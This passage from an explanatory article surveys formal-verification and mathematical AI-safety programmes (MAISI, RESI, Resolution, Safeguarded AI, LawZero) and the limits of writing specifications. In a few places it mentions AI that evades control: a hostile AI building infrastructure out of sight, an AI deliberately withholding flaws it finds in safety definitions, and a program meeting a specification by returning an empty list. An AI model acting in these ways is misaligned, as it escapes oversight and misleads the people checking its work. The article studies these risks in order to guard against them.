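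HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent for this narrower aim. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Software is also easier to model than a warehouse, because it interacts mostly with other software. But a proof that a firewall is secure does not show that the AI that wrote it is safe.

### Three new organisations

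Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area, has not yet begun its main work. Its first full research semester is due to start in January 2027, according to Be Giant. The institute plans to bring together up to 30 mathematics professors for a semester to learn from developers of the most advanced models. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it has US$10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving.

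MAISI aims to find ways to quantify the risks of AI. Tsimerman also wants to know how to work out from the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network what the network has learned and how it makes decisions. He says that the field does not yet have the right ideas for a safe superintelligence. MAISI plans to publish in lecture notes and blogs where peer review would be too slow.

RESI, the institute founded by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and Kalai, wants AI to be safe by design. Its researchers would define a safety property in advance, then invent a mechanism that provably has it under stated assumptions, as cryptographers do. They also plan to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems. For example, one program might be allowed to read secret files but not use the internet, while another can use the internet but not read the files. Neither program can leak the secrets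 alone, but together they can if they are able to exchange messages.

These are also plans. RESI, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, lists possible topics for its working groups, from verification to legal mechanisms, and says it will decide the topics and leaders "soon".

A third organisation, Resolution, comes closer to how developers train AI. Its founders come from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI safety via debate, leads it. Resolution hopes to prove that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour rare enough, provided that developers use enough training and data. It does not expect to prove this for neural networks. Its theorems would assume that training has certain properties, and experiments would then help developers bring real training closer to those assumptions. Such a guarantee might not specify how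 much training is enough. The guarantee that AIQI "eventually" does well has the same weakness.

| Programme | What it would prove | About which system | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's Agent Foundations | How an ideal agent should reason | Agents of any design | Team closed in 2024 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | That specified harms are impossible or unlikely | An AI in a modelled setting | Framework |
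| Safeguarded AI, since 2026 | That software has key security properties | Software that AI helps write | Funding teams |
| Resolution | That enough training makes unsafe behaviour rare | An idealised training process | Starting up |
| MAISI | Still open | Neural networks, among others | First full semester planned for January 2027 |
| RESI | That new mechanisms are safe, or that some goals are unattainable | Future systems built around those mechanisms | Choosing topics |

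### What would the specification be?

The robot's rule, "never drive into anything", was easy to write down, but rules against most harms are not. One reader of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* considered a program that controls two motors. We could prove that it never runs them in opposite directions, or even that it always does what its designers want. But an innocent-looking series of requests from the program might still trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. To rule that out, we would need a description of every system the program might affect. We could instead forbid it from affecting anything, but then it would be useless.

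Neural networks add a second difficulty, because nobody can predict what they will do from their parameters. Ammann's programme has a partial answer called a neural certificate. Suppose a network steers a drone towards a landing pad. If we can show that each step at least halves the drone's distance from the pad, then a drone that starts 16 metres away will be within 2 centimetres after ten steps, and we don't need to understand how the network does it. For harder tasks, a second network can search for another quantity that always shrinks, and a small, trusted program can check that it does. This method suits goals such as stability, but it is much harder to think of a quantity that shrinks whenever an AI gives honest advice.

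In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes having a powerful network write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets a specification. People would then use the program rather than the network. AI has succeeded at writing such programs and proofs in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to put a larger share of what they know into such programs. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours verified software but doesn't think it can replace safety research, partly because developers who gave up generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This seems a serious problem for Tegmark's proposal unless his conjecture is true.

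Another approach does not require a formal specification of harm. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes an AI with no goals of its own that estimates the probability that another system's planned action will cause harm, and blocks the action if harm is likely. This could cover harms that nobody has defined mathematically, but people would have to trust the AI's estimates.

Stephen Omohundro, who commented on Dickson's essay, mainly wants proofs that computers, networks and chips can withstand attacks by AI. Another reader objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro accepted that this might be a huge problem.

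### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of formal rules. Even if they had one, he thinks it would be very hard to measure the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees from it.

Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience. That may be true, but those laws don't provide a usable model. Another reader pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water could not predict in detail how it freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and much of the content of those approximations comes from experiments.

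A better reply is that each guarantee needs a model of only part of the world, though the strength of this reply depends on which part. For a firewall, it may be enough to model some software and the messages that reach it. But the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks proving a new piece of DNA harmless would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), Dalrymple wrote that people would eventually be able to model everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on. Safeguarded AI's work on cybersecurity doesn't need that to be true.

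Omissions are more dangerous when a system is searching for ways to succeed, because a capable AI may find whatever its designers left out. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used a program modelled on evolution to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program found one without the capacitors engineers normally rely on. The circuit's tracks acted as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI took this as a reason to want theory as well as tests, but a proof about a simulated circuit board without radio waves would not have ruled this out in the real one.

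Ammann's programme therefore includes tools that check, while a system runs, whether the world still fits the model. If the warehouse robot took unusually long to slow down at a routine stop, such a tool could switch it to a lower speed. This would not help if the robot's first stop on the wet floor was an emergency stop.

### Will the theory come too late?

When RESI addresses whether its approach is fast enough, it first says "It has to be", but this doesn't show that it is. RESI argues more convincingly that an incomplete theory can still be useful, because a good definition or an impossibility result can improve current systems. It adds that fields such as cryptography have sometimes moved quickly once the right people worked on the right questions. Resolution is investing heavily in AI that does research, but is not confident that this will work in time either.

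Proofs have become much easier to get since these programmes began. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and AI has since exceeded that. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described these results on his blog, and all the proofs have versions that a computer can check in Lean.

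This should help most where safety researchers already have a precise question. Resolution notes that work on understanding what models know has produced conjectures in complexity theory, the field both of these results belong to. Easier proofs also matter for verified software, because the effort of proving a system correct used to grow steeply with its size.

But mathematicians had stated both problems precisely long before AI solved them, and no one has a precise statement of "this AI is safe". Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people wanted. Suppose we ask an AI for a program that sorts a list, and our specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and that is easy to prove. The specification must also require that the output contain the same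 items as the input. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will need to check.

Mathematicians have noticed the same shift in their own work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says his second-best theorem took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that experts in each subject guide the building of formal libraries, the collections of definitions and results that computer-checked proofs depend on.

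### Can AI choose the definitions too?

AI can already help to find bad definitions. RESI plans to use it to stress-test them, and Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. An AI asked for a useless program that meets the sorting specification could suggest the one that returns an empty list. A person would see the problem at once and could fix the specification. Failing to find a bad case is weaker evidence about a definition than finding one, because the AI may have missed a bad case or deliberately withheld it. Ammann says that how much AI can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable it is. Models from different companies could check each other's work, but they might miss the same problems.

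It is harder to say whether AI can invent good definitions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction, so AI can clearly do more than recombine known steps. But that construction had a clear test, whether it proved the conjecture, and there is no comparable test for a proposed definition of safety. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. It says there is no apparent reason why machines could not acquire that judgement, but warns that mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch.

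Bridge principles are partly empirical, and AI can help more directly with experiments. It could plan braking tests on a hundred kinds of floor, or look for places where real training departs from a theorem's assumptions. Resolution expects its theories to be "toy" versions of reality, so experiments would add confidence even when there is a formal proof.

Some choices in a specification are not technical. The warehouse robot can be faster or safer, and someone has to decide how much risk to the workers is acceptable. An AI could calculate how many injuries to expect at each speed, but that doesn't settle how many are acceptable or who should decide. Safeguarded AI funds research on how the people affected could make such choices together.
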